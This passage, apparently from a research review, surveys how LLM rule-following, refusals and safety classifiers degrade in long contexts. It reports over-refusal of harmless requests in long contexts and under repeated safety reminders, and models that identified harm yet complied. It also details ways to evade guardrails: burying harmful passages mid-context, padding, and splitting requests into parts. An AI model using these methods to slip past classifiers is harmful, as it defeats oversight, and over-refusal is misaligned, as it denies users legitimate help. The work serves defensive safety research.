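| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
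| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Never "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Begin with a status label | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an audit marker | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 | 100 → 100 |

Gamage's table supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. Most of the decline is in compliance with the rule against bullet points, with a smaller decline for the rule against code blocks in Mistral. Compliance with other prohibitions barely changed, and Qwen often broke a requirement from the start. Gamage classed the bullet-point and incident-number rules as equally hard, but at turn 5 Mistral and Qwen followed the incident-number rule every time and the bullet-point rule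 only 60–73% of the time. Bullet points are a natural format for an incident report, so the strength of the habit a rule has to suppress may matter more than whether the rule is phrased as a prohibition.

For the other eight models, Gamage recorded only how often a report broke at least one rule. Between turns 5 and 25, that rate rose from 3% to 47% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16% to 27% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o broke at least one rule in every report at turn 5 and in 87% at turn 25, so the length of the conversation doesn't explain its failures.

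Models broke the rules more often in longer contexts, and the number of turns had no clear effect once Gamage accounted for token count. Violations also increased when Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools. Neutral descriptions of similar length produced 38% of that increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama, so length alone explains less than half of the effect. Text that resembles the task seems to weaken the rules' effect more than filler does, as the dilution formula would predict if such text gets higher attention scores.

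Results from other tests differ on how much compliance falls. Zhu and Yuan extended their conversations to 50 turns with six models, leaving out the weakest. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 (4 failures in 72 trials) and 90.3% at turn 50 (7 failures in 72). Five of the seven failures at turn 50 involved numerical rules, and in each the model could restate the rule but miscounted within its own reply. Those five look more like difficulty following the rule than the rule losing influence.

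*SEQUOR* (2026) found a steeper decline in 50-turn conversations where the active constraints changed along the way. In one of its settings, most models fell below 60% accuracy by turn 50, although every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-235B also declined but stayed above 70%. Distance from the start of the conversation cannot explain this result, because the active constraints were recent. The accumulated history may have interfered with them.

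In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversations, scores had no meaningful relationship with the number of turns, and models followed early instructions as well or better when the user's audio was longer. Unusually, the researchers had removed errors from the assistant's earlier replies, so a longer history gave the model more correct examples to imitate.

A model's own replies may explain part of the disagreement. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, kept standing instructions in a fixed block at the top of a small Mistral model's context and varied what happened to its old replies. The adherence score was 6.63 when they kept all replies and 7.89 when they discarded them. Discarding replies also shortens the context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the model imitating its old replies. Still,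 the result fits with Xiang's result on language, in that replies that follow a rule help the model keep following it, and replies that break it may lead the model to keep breaking it. Imitation could also explain some of Gamage's pattern, since a reply with an incident number gives the model an example to copy, while a reply without bullet points doesn't show that a rule exists. Gamage considered this explanation but could not separate it from dilution.

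### From format rules to safety rules

The rules in these experiments mostly concerned format, language, style or facts. Researchers favor such rules because a program can check them in every reply. Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on disclosing internal server names, since both suppress something the model would otherwise write and safety training reinforces neither. Gamage acknowledges that nobody has tested whether compliance with the two bans decays at the same rate.

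Safety rules may last longer than formatting rules. A request for a password shares words with a rule about passwords, so it should raise the rule's attention scores just when the rule is needed. Hong and colleagues point out that a formatting rule applies even when it has little in common with the current topic. A ban on bullet points, for example, still applies to a question about server logs, but the question shouldn't raise the ban's attention scores in the same way. Safety training also teaches the model to refuse requests involving widely recognised harms, independently of the system prompt. That training doesn't cover a company's own confidentiality rule, so the formatting results are probably a better guide to company rules than to refusals of, say, weapons requests.

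Other differences make safety rules more fragile. A user rarely pushes for bullet points but may push hard for confidential information, and in Kruthof's experiments models departed from constraints under much milder pressure. A safety rule can also go untested for 50 turns and then fail on the one occasion that matters, so good behavior up to that point is weak evidence that the rule will hold.

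The format results also vary too much between models to support a specific number of turns after which a safety rule stops working.

### Placement and reminders

A rule that appears only at the top tends to lose its positional advantage as the window fills. Placing the rule only at the end keeps it as close as possible to the answer. In a chat, however, the user's message normally comes last, so the developer would have to insert a new system message before every reply or put the rule in a message without the system role's authority.

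Putting the rule in both places avoids that choice, though the evidence that repetition helps comes mainly from other tasks. In the lookup test by Liu and colleagues and the math test by Zhang and colleagues, it helped with a task the model had to do immediately, which is easier than following a rule while doing other work.

Periodic reminders have more direct support. Li and colleagues measured a benefit late in conversations, and Zhu and Yuan found that restating the active rule before the model's answer recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. The rest of the loss remained, as one would expect if models often break rules they can still recall.

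Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. Compliance with the bullet-point rule has fallen to 50% by then, so a rule that must not fail needs restating much sooner. Gamage also suggests converting the intervals into tokens, about 15,000 for Mistral, which makes more sense because tokens predicted failure better than turns did.

If a developer repeats a 500-token policy at every turn and leaves the old copies in place, 50 turns add 25,000 tokens to the context. Keeping only the newest copy near the end adds 500 tokens to each request.

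Reminders can also keep a model following a rule that no longer applies. When the user had changed a rule but the reminder still contained the old version, the models that Zhu and Yuan tested followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the reminder eliminated this error. Software that repeats rules automatically therefore needs a reliable way to update its reminders when the rules change.

Repeating safety rules also risks making a model over-cautious. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that system prompts mainly change a model's general readiness to refuse (response bias), rather than its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones (discriminability). If repeated prompts work the same way, frequent safety reminders would prevent some harmful answers but also cause more refusals of harmless requests. A test of reminders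 should therefore include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

### Recency and authority

Strengthening the earliest rule is not always right, because later text is often a legitimate update. Zhu and Yuan give the example of a user who asks for only Spanish restaurants and later says to switch to French ones if there are none. A model that always favored the earliest instruction would ignore this change, but if it always favored the latest, instructions in any newly opened document would override the developer's, which is the weakness prompt injection exploits.

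An instruction hierarchy settles such conflicts by giving priority to the instruction with higher privilege. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), which credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues in 2024, defines privilege as the authority an instruction gets from the trust placed in its source. *IHDec* (2026) applies the hierarchy to long conversations by ranking the system prompt first, then all user messages, then the assistant's earlier replies, and finally retrieved documents and other data. An old user message therefore has the same rank as a new one.

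*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) uses a similar ranking and gives the example of a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation. If the model then opens an email that asks for those details, the email ranks lowest, so the model can use it as information but should not follow the request.

Roles alone don't resolve a conflict between two instructions from the same source. There, recency is usually the sensible guide:

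| Earlier instruction | Later instruction | Which should apply |
|---|---|---|
| System: keep project details internal | Email opened by a tool: send the project details | Earlier |
| System: keep project details internal | User: send the details to an outside contact | Earlier |
| User: recommend Spanish restaurants | User: recommend French restaurants instead | Later |
| System: keep project details internal | System: this project is now public | Later |

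Developers teach a model an instruction hierarchy by training it on conversations where instructions from different roles conflict and rewarding it for following the one with more authority. The training dataset *IH-Challenge* (2026) includes a 1-to-5 scale for judging whether a response respected the hierarchy. It also includes messages that impersonate system instructions, so a model has to rely on the role a message arrived in rather than on any claim in the text about its priority.

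This training teaches a model to follow an old system rule over a recent message based on their roles rather than their positions. But the model still applies that ranking through the same attention mechanism. In a long context, the tokens that mark a passage's role may be thousands of tokens away from an instruction within it, and the conflicting system rule may be even farther away. Hierarchy training could therefore reduce positional effects without removing them.

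Little of the evidence on instruction hierarchies directly tests how long a safety instruction at the top keeps working. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests only bounded conflicts and leaves longer interactions to later work. It argues that a fair test of longer interactions must specify how authorised instructions change and how earlier actions affect later ones, as well as adding turns. Otherwise, a lower score could reflect a harder task, a longer context or accumulated errors instead of a failure to respect the hierarchy. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, models are trained on a fixed set of fewer than five levels, and it is unclear whether this training generalises to the larger number of sources that an agent may encounter.

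*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses a language model to locate the two conflicting constraints in a prompt, then strengthens the one from the system message and suppresses the one from the user. This is more selective than split-softmax, which boosts the whole system prompt whether or not anything conflicts with it. But if the language model misses the rule or wrongly identifies a harmless request as conflicting with it, the intervention strengthens or suppresses the wrong text.

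## Whether refusal depends on where the harmful request stands

In most tests of refusal, the harmful request is short and comes right before the model's answer. In real use, it can be anywhere in the context. Sometimes nobody states it, and it only becomes clear when the model puts several passages together.

When a model fails to refuse, there are three possible explanations. It may not have noticed the harm, or it may have noticed and complied anyway. It may also have become unable to do the task in such a long context, so that it neither refuses nor helps. A count of refusals can't separate these explanations, but other evidence can:

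| Explanation | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Not noticed | An instruction to check for harm brings the refusals back |
| Noticed but not acted on | The model's written reasoning identifies the harm, and the model complies anyway |
| Unable to do the task | The model also fails at harmless tasks of the same kind and length |

### A request before or after a document

In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) paired harmful instructions with web documents on related topics, such as fraud, self-harm and hate speech. The 1,543 cases average 5,424 words. Each of 16 models answered every case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after. A case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. The models also answered each instruction once without the document.

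All 16 models scored lower with the document, by 12 to 61 percentage points. The table shows six of them. The last column, which is not from the paper, is the square of the score for the instruction alone, for reasons explained below.

| Model | Instruction alone | With document, safe in both orders | Expected from scoring alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88.4% |
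| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The drop combines the effect of the context the document adds with the effect of scoring both orders, which gives the model two chances to fail instead of one. If a model answers safely 90% of the time in each order, and the two answers are independent, both will be safe 81% of the time. The last column applies this calculation to each model. The calculation probably overstates the effect of the scoring, because a model that fails a difficult case in one order is likely to fail it in the other.

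The stricter scoring could explain the whole drop for Mixtral and about three quarters of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it explains less than a third for Llama-3.1-8B. The documents therefore made some models less safe, though the effect is smaller than the raw differences.

Lu and colleagues also report only the combined rate, so the scores can't be used to tell which order is worse. They describe two cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B complied when the instruction came before the document and answered safely when it came after, but these were selected cases and serve only as illustrations. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured an effect in the same direction in older and mostly small models, which refused a request less often when long harmless text followed it than when the request came at the end.

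The causal mask limits the possible explanations for this effect. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that text after a request cannot change how the model represents the request's tokens, because those tokens can't attend to anything later. The later text can still change the model's state at the point where the answer begins. If a model refuses a request that stands alone but complies when a document follows it, the request's representation is the same in both cases, so the failure must arise in how that information reaches the answer. A document placed before the request could also change the request's own representation.

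That argument fits "noticed but not acted on" better than "not noticed", although the distinction is unclear. The request's tokens may carry a signal of harm that never influences the answer, and it is debatable whether that counts as noticing.

The topic of the document also affects safety. Lu and colleagues tested four models on 400 cases, using the instruction alone or with one of three contexts of equal length: random words, an unrelated document, or the original related document. All four models were least safe with the related document. Random words and unrelated documents had similar effects.

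In another test, they built contexts of increasing length by adding the most relevant paragraphs first. The Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with the first 500 words and then hardly changed. Part of that first drop may again come from the scoring, because an instruction without a document has only one order. Similarly, in Gamage's experiments on formatting rules, text that resembled the task did more damage than neutral text.

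All 16 models in *LongSafety* now have newer successors.

### Padding around an agent's task

Refusal rates become harder to interpret in much longer contexts. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks that require a model to call several simulated tools, for instance to search the web and then post on social media. The researchers added up to 200,000 tokens of padding, either before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm, or descriptions of other tasks. To keep difficulty from affecting the results, they chose the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions.

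With random tokens after the task, the four models behaved very differently. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate began at about 80% and fell as the padding grew. Hadeliya and colleagues report this fall inconsistently. Their abstract gives a final rate of about 10%, but their results section says the rate halved, which would leave it at about 40%. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dipped slightly, then rose sharply near the limit of its context window.

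Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless versions of the same tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could no longer do the work. The sharpest drop came between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although the model has a window of 2 million. Its missing refusals at the longest lengths therefore reflect inability, not simply a greater willingness to help with harm, and are weak evidence of what a model that could still do the tasks would have done.

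GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals are equally weak evidence of greater safety. Its score on the harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found a similar rise in refusals of harmless questions that contained a false assumption. Claude Haiku refused none of them in a context of 2,000 tokens and 89.6% at 128,000. Sonnet 5, a newer model, refused 78.8% at 512,000 tokens.

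Hadeliya and colleagues also compared padding before the task with padding after it, in GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast. They measured how much of each harmful task the models completed, not how often they refused. Both models kept their ability longer when the padding came first, which put the task close to the answer. A late position can therefore make a harmful request easier to carry out as well as easier to recognize. These effects work against each other, so the position with the fewest completed harmful tasks isn't necessarily the one where refusal works best.

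The experiment has other limits. It covers 44 tasks, and a language model judged the refusals. The companies that provided access to the models may have applied their own filters, whose blocks would look like refusals by the model. Random tokens are unlike the code and tool output that fill a real agent's context. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

### Delayed refusal

An agent can also refuse after it has started work. Hadeliya and colleagues call a refusal delayed if the model made at least one tool call first, and immediate if it made none. Delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but it grew in longer contexts, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

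A delayed refusal can come too late to prevent all of the harm, because the agent may already have gathered information about a person or sent data to an outside service. A benchmark that records only whether the model refused would count this as a success.

Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models delay refusal because many tools have both harmless and harmful uses. A web search can look acceptable even when the final step, such as publishing false claims, does not. Position could also contribute. With 100,000 tokens of padding after the task, the original request is far from the point where the model writes, while the next harmful step is close. A model that overlooks the request might still recognize the harmful step when it is about to write it. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it would account for the larger share of delayed refusals in long contexts.

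### A request at the end of a long conversation

Sometimes the newest request stays at the end of the context while the history before it grows. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested models with a simulated user who kept pressing after refusals. Nearly all the models' replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh message.

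After 30 to 40 messages, the simulated user's messages became milder, and about half or more of them were safe for much of the remaining conversation. The models' replies stayed less safe and worsened near the end. If refusal depended only on the latest message, the replies should have become safer too, so something earlier in the conversation was probably still affecting them.

The experiment does not show that accumulated context is the only cause, as its researchers acknowledge. A long history also contains repeated pressure and examples of the model complying, which the model may imitate. To isolate the effect of length, a test would need an equally long history of harmless conversation before the same final request.

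### Harmful text inside a harmless task

A user may also ask for something ordinary, such as a translation, and supply a text that contains harmful material. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine such tasks. They counted an output as harmful if a moderation classifier flagged it. Averaged over the tasks, the rate of harmful outputs was 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.3% for the much older Llama 3. Translation had the highest rate, at 51.2% across all models.

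Chu and colleagues treat refusal as the right response and compare it to the duties of a professional translator. That standard is debatable, since a moderator or journalist may have good reason to translate hate speech. Either way, the policy shouldn't depend on which paragraph contains the harmful text.

The position test placed one hateful passage of about 100 tokens in each of five positions among four harmless passages of the same length. It covered six older models, including Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo, and human annotators judged the outputs. In the translation task, the four models with stronger defenses produced harmful output most often when the hateful passage was somewhere in the middle. Llama 3's rate of harmful output peaked at 80.0% with the passage in third position, and Llama 2's at 51.1% with it in fourth. Harmful output was generally hardest to get from the last position,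 which had the lowest rate of the five for Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo.

The two weaker models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, showed the opposite pattern. Their rate of harmful output fell in the middle because they often left the middle passage out of the translation, not because they refused. Counting only harmful outputs can make such omissions look like safe behavior, and they occurred here in a context of only 500 tokens.

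The share of harmful text also mattered. In contexts of about 1,000 tokens, Chu and colleagues started with one harmful passage followed by harmless ones, then replaced the harmless passages with copies of it until the whole context was harmful. As the harmful share rose from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful output fell by 29 to 49 points in Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. This fits the dilution explanation if a larger share makes harm easier to recognize. But each added copy also brought harmful text closer to the answer, so distance could explain part of the effect.

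A further test kept the harmful share at 100% and increased total length by repeating the same passage. Most models' safety hardly changed. Llama 2 and Llama 3 became less safe, by up to 8 and 21 points respectively, but only near the limit of their context windows. Length alone therefore seems to have mattered less than the mixture of harmful and harmless text, although repeating one passage is a very artificial way to lengthen a context.

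These are the clearest measurements of how a harmful passage's position affects refusal, but they don't transfer easily to current systems. The texts were short, the models were old, and the only harm tested was hate speech, the category that models handled best in the main experiment.

### Stated requests and inferred objectives

Newer models handle a plainly stated request much better, even in a long text. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests. In one condition, the context included the full request word for word. In three others, the model had to infer the same objective from separate parts, none of which stated it completely. The researchers ran each condition both without background text and with the request or its parts placed at random positions within 16,000 or 64,000 tokens from books.

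The table gives the percentage of safe responses. The figures for inferred objectives are averages over the three conditions.

| Model | Stated: no background, 16,000, 64,000 tokens | Inferred: no background, 16,000, 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100, 100, 100 | 85, 71, 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100, 100, 100 | 81, 60, 52 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100, 99, 98 | 91, 58, 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100, 96, 96 | 35, 15, 15 |
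| Gemini 3 Flash | 100, 72, 55 | 27, 5, 6 |
| Average of 15 models | 100, 96, 95 | 55, 43, 42 |

For explicit requests, the average fell by only 5 points in 64,000 tokens of text. Most models therefore recognized these requests almost wherever they appeared. Gemini 3 Flash, a widely used model, is a large exception, and the average hides its serious failure. The proprietary models in this test also have newer successors, but they are several generations newer than those in Chu and colleagues' position test.

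Models were far less safe when they had to infer the objective, and most of the gap was there before any background text was added. Adding 16,000 tokens lowered average safety by 12 points, and going from 16,000 to 64,000 lowered it by only one more. Dilution is probably not the main cause, since the second increase cut the relevant text's share of the context to about a quarter of what it had been, with little further effect. The main difficulty seems to be judging an unstated objective. A long context makes this worse in some models, and much worse in GPT-oss-120b.

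Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful objective, so a partial answer counted as safe. The true refusal rates are probably lower than they appear in the table.

They also varied the position of the parts for GPT-oss-120b across four regions of the context, from start to end. The safety rate changed little, with no dip in the middle. The distance between the parts had a clearer effect. In contexts of 16,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b was safe in 79% of cases when the parts were next to each other and 58% when they were spread through the text. The difference was much smaller for GPT-oss-20b (70% against 67%). A test that only moves a single passage would miss this kind of failure.

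### Whether the model noticed the harm

Fu and colleagues ruled out inability to combine the parts of a request as the main explanation for their results. They built harmless counterparts of the requests, divided them in the same way, and measured whether models could work out the objective. GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash worked it out in 95–100% of cases at every length. Yet at 64,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to only 2% of the harmful objectives in two of the three conditions. The models could evidently combine the parts, but they failed either to judge the result correctly or to act on that judgment.

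Chu and colleagues tested whether models had detected the harm by telling them to check the supplied text before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. The models' judgments of the text matched their decisions to translate or refuse in more than 93.5% of cases. If a model refuses nearly every text it has judged harmful, it probably had not made that judgment when it complied earlier.

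The instruction may have made the models more cautious in general, as a repeated safety reminder might. Chu and colleagues tested it only with harmful texts, so they could not rule this out. A result from Lu and colleagues has the same problem. A strong safety prompt raised GPT-4o's two-order score from 40.4% to 95.2% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13.4% to 84.4%, but their benchmark had no harmless requests, so they could not measure whether the prompt also made the models refuse those more often.

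In an added system prompt, Fu and colleagues asked the model to consider the harm in the combined information. They also tested the prompt on 100 harmless but sensitive requests.

| Model | Safe responses, without → with prompt | Refusals of harmless requests, without → with prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% → 76% | 3.3% → 1.7% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68% → 97% | 4.7% → 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% → 99% | 2.3% → 13.3% |

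GPT-4.1 became much safer without refusing more harmless requests, so general caution can't explain its improvement. It could detect the harm but usually needed the prompt to do so. For the other two models, part of the gain may come from refusing more often in general.

The most direct evidence comes from the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Fu and colleagues classified GPT-oss-20b's responses to inferred objectives in 16,000-token contexts at three levels of reasoning effort.

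| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not identified | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, the model had failed to identify the harm in almost four fifths of its unsafe responses. More reasoning removed most of these failures but only halved the number of cases where the model gave a warning and complied anyway. At high effort, those cases made up more than two fifths of the remaining unsafe responses.

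Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what determined an answer, and this breakdown covers one small open model. Extra reasoning also improved safety in the larger GPT-oss-120b, most of all in long contexts. With no background text, the safety rate rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 92% at high effort. At 64,000 tokens, it rose from 12% to 63%.

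## Whether safety classifiers find harmful passages in long text

A guardrail only labels text, so its mistakes are easier to interpret than an assistant model's failures to refuse. Developers have mostly trained and tested guardrails on short text. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) collected samples from 17 safety benchmarks, each with an average sample length of about 400 words or less. They then tested whether guardrails still label these samples correctly inside much longer text.

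### The LongGuard experiment

Chen and colleagues took samples already labeled safe or unsafe and padded them with harmless text from English Wikipedia. They call the test SafetyNIAH, after the "needle in a haystack" tests of recall. The total length doubled in steps from 256 to 32,768 words. The sample came at the start, at the end, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the padding. The guardrail judged a user's prompt in some tests and a model's response in others. To keep harmful material out of the padding, the researchers discarded every passage that any of several guardrails flagged.

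They ran 13 open guardrail models on the resulting 30,400 texts. Two of the models each have a strict and a loose setting, which makes 15 configurations. The table shows seven of them. Unsafe recall is the percentage of unsafe texts that the guardrail labels unsafe, and safe recall is the percentage of safe texts that it labels safe.

| Guardrail | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 → 32,768 words |
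|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 81.1 → 79.9 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 67.2 → 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 81.5 → 89.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 84.8 → 95.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 92.1 → 98.3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.8 → 100.0 |
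| WildGuard-7B | 86.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 83.8 → 56.9 |

Over all 15 configurations, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points between the shortest and longest texts, while safe recall changed by about one point. The steady average for safe texts is weak evidence of accuracy, because in 11 configurations safe recall rose while unsafe recall fell, as happens when a classifier answers "safe" more often regardless of the text. ShieldGemma had perfect safe recall at 16,384 words because it labeled everything safe.

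The largest falls in safe recall, 27 points for WildGuard and 32 for NemotronGuardV3-8B, have a different cause. At 32,768 words, more than a third of the two models' outputs contained no usable label, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors.

When the padding was real chat logs, source code or Chinese text instead of Wikipedia text, six of the guardrails still lost between 33 and 41 points of unsafe recall over the same range of lengths.

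### Dilution and length

The harmful passage makes up a smaller share of these texts as they get longer, so either length or dilution could cause the misses. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues built another 8,800 texts by repeating an unsafe passage until it filled the whole length, which kept the harmful share at 100%. Unsafe recall on these texts fell 18 points as length increased, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with a 51-point drop, from 76.0% to 25.1%, on the texts with harmless padding.

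This is good evidence that dilution hurt performance more than length did, though the control probably exaggerates the difference. Repetition puts harmful text at every depth, including right before the guardrail outputs its label, so it removes the effects of position as well as dilution. It also gives the guardrail hundreds of chances to detect the same passage. Without the repetition, length alone might lower the score by more than 18 points.

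Experiments with retrieved documents complicate the dilution account. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia documents to 6,795 harmful queries and compared the verdicts of five guardrails with and without them. Adding five documents changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 24% for Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the changes were from a correct "unsafe" to "safe". But adding just one document caused most of the changes, and adding ten caused few more. The researchers therefore doubt that length or the number of documents is the main cause.

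The direction of the changes fits dilution better than the number of changes does. With one document, 55% of Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts were new misses and the rest were corrections. With ten documents, 95% were new misses. For Llama Guard 3, the share of new misses rose from 50% to 75%. The first document seems to change verdicts in both directions, perhaps because the input no longer resembles the short queries in the guardrail's training data. Further documents then shift the verdicts toward "safe".

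The two studies disagree about how added text on the same topic affects classifiers. In LongGuard, unsafe recall was 2 to 4 points higher with related padding than with random. She et al. found that relevant documents tended to disturb verdicts more than random ones, although Llama Guard 4 showed the opposite pattern on queries. The effects were small in both studies, but the assistant models that Lu et al. tested became clearly less safe when the document was on the same topic as the request.

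### Where in the text guardrails miss harm

Chen and colleagues found that guardrails detected harmful passages more often at the start or end of a prompt than in the middle, and that the difference grew with prompt length. Average unsafe recall was 7 points higher at the start and end than at the three middle positions in 256-word prompts, and 31 points higher in 16,384-word prompts.

At 32,768 words, passages at the end of a prompt lost most of their advantage, and unsafe recall for them dropped from 55% to 31%. Veseli and colleagues found the opposite for question answering, where late text kept its advantage as the window filled. Results at this length, the longest setting, are hard to interpret because several guardrails also began to produce unusable outputs. The text comes to more than 40,000 tokens, which exceeds the context window of some of the underlying models.

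For responses, the gap in unsafe recall between the edges and the middle grew from almost nothing to 18 points at 16,384 words. Recall was highest at the beginning at every length, but no higher at the end than in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that guardrails search both ends of a prompt for the user's instruction but classify a response mainly by its opening. That would make sense if most harmful responses in the training data begin by agreeing to help, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

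These averages combine guardrails that behave very differently. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, NemotronReasoning-4B, GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B had gaps of 38 to 44 points between the edges and the middle. WildGuard and ShieldGemma found almost nothing at any position. For both Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard-Stream, recall fell by very different amounts on prompts and on responses.

Chen and colleagues class GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B as robust, although PolyGuard missed half of the unsafe texts at 32,768 words. PolyGuard also flagged between 22% and 33% of safe texts, so part of its high recall comes from flagging text too readily. It's unclear why these two are more robust. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest model tested and reasons before it answers, but PolyGuard is one of the smaller models. GuardReasoner and NemotronReasoning also write out their reasoning, yet they were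 among the worst at finding harmful passages in the middle of a text.

Developers can also prompt much larger general-purpose models to act as classifiers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) asked three Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, both in short prompts and alongside whole code repositories in prompts of up to about a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of the requests in short prompts and 6.1% of those in long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.0% and 13.4%. The small Flash Lite model missed 11.4% in short prompts and 55.4% in long ones. The requests were at the start, at the end or just before the last repository, so the test provides little evidence about the middle. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) found that newer frontier models miss more dangerous actions in very long transcripts, most of all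 in the middle, and that reasoning reduces the problem.

### General models asked to list harmful sentences

A moderator may need to know which sentences in a text are harmful, as well as whether the whole text is. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three chat models (Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) numbered lists of sentences from tweets and Wikipedia comments, and asked for the numbers of those that were hateful, offensive or toxic. The lists ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens, and the two models with longer context windows also received lists of 15,000 and 30,000 tokens. Each setting had 128 random lists.

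When the models judged one sentence at a time, they missed few harmful sentences but flagged far too many overall. Llama-3 caught 89% of the hateful sentences but flagged 71% of all sentences, when only 38% were hateful. When the models judged sentences in a list, the number they flagged was much closer to the true number, but they often picked the wrong ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a list helps a model estimate how many sentences are harmful, but not identify which ones.

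Here too, when the researchers diluted a fixed number of harmful sentences with more harmless ones, the models found fewer of the harmful sentences, and a smaller fraction of their flags were correct. Raising the harmful share of the text from 5% to 50% increased both measures. A score that gives equal weight to harmful and harmless sentences peaked when about a quarter of the text was harmful, because above that level the models also mislabeled more of the harmless sentences.

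Ghorbanpour and Fraser tested position by putting all the harmful sentences in one third of a 1,500-token list. The models generally did best when they were in the first third and worst when they were in the last. Mistral was a partial exception because it did slightly better with the middle third than the first on two of the three datasets.

The models' better detection of early sentences matches LongGuard's results for responses, but their worse detection of the last sentences contradicts its results for prompts. The answer format may explain some of this, because the models had to give the sentence numbers in ascending order, and an answer that stopped too soon would leave out the last ones. The lists were also far shorter than most of LongGuard's texts and consisted of unrelated sentences.

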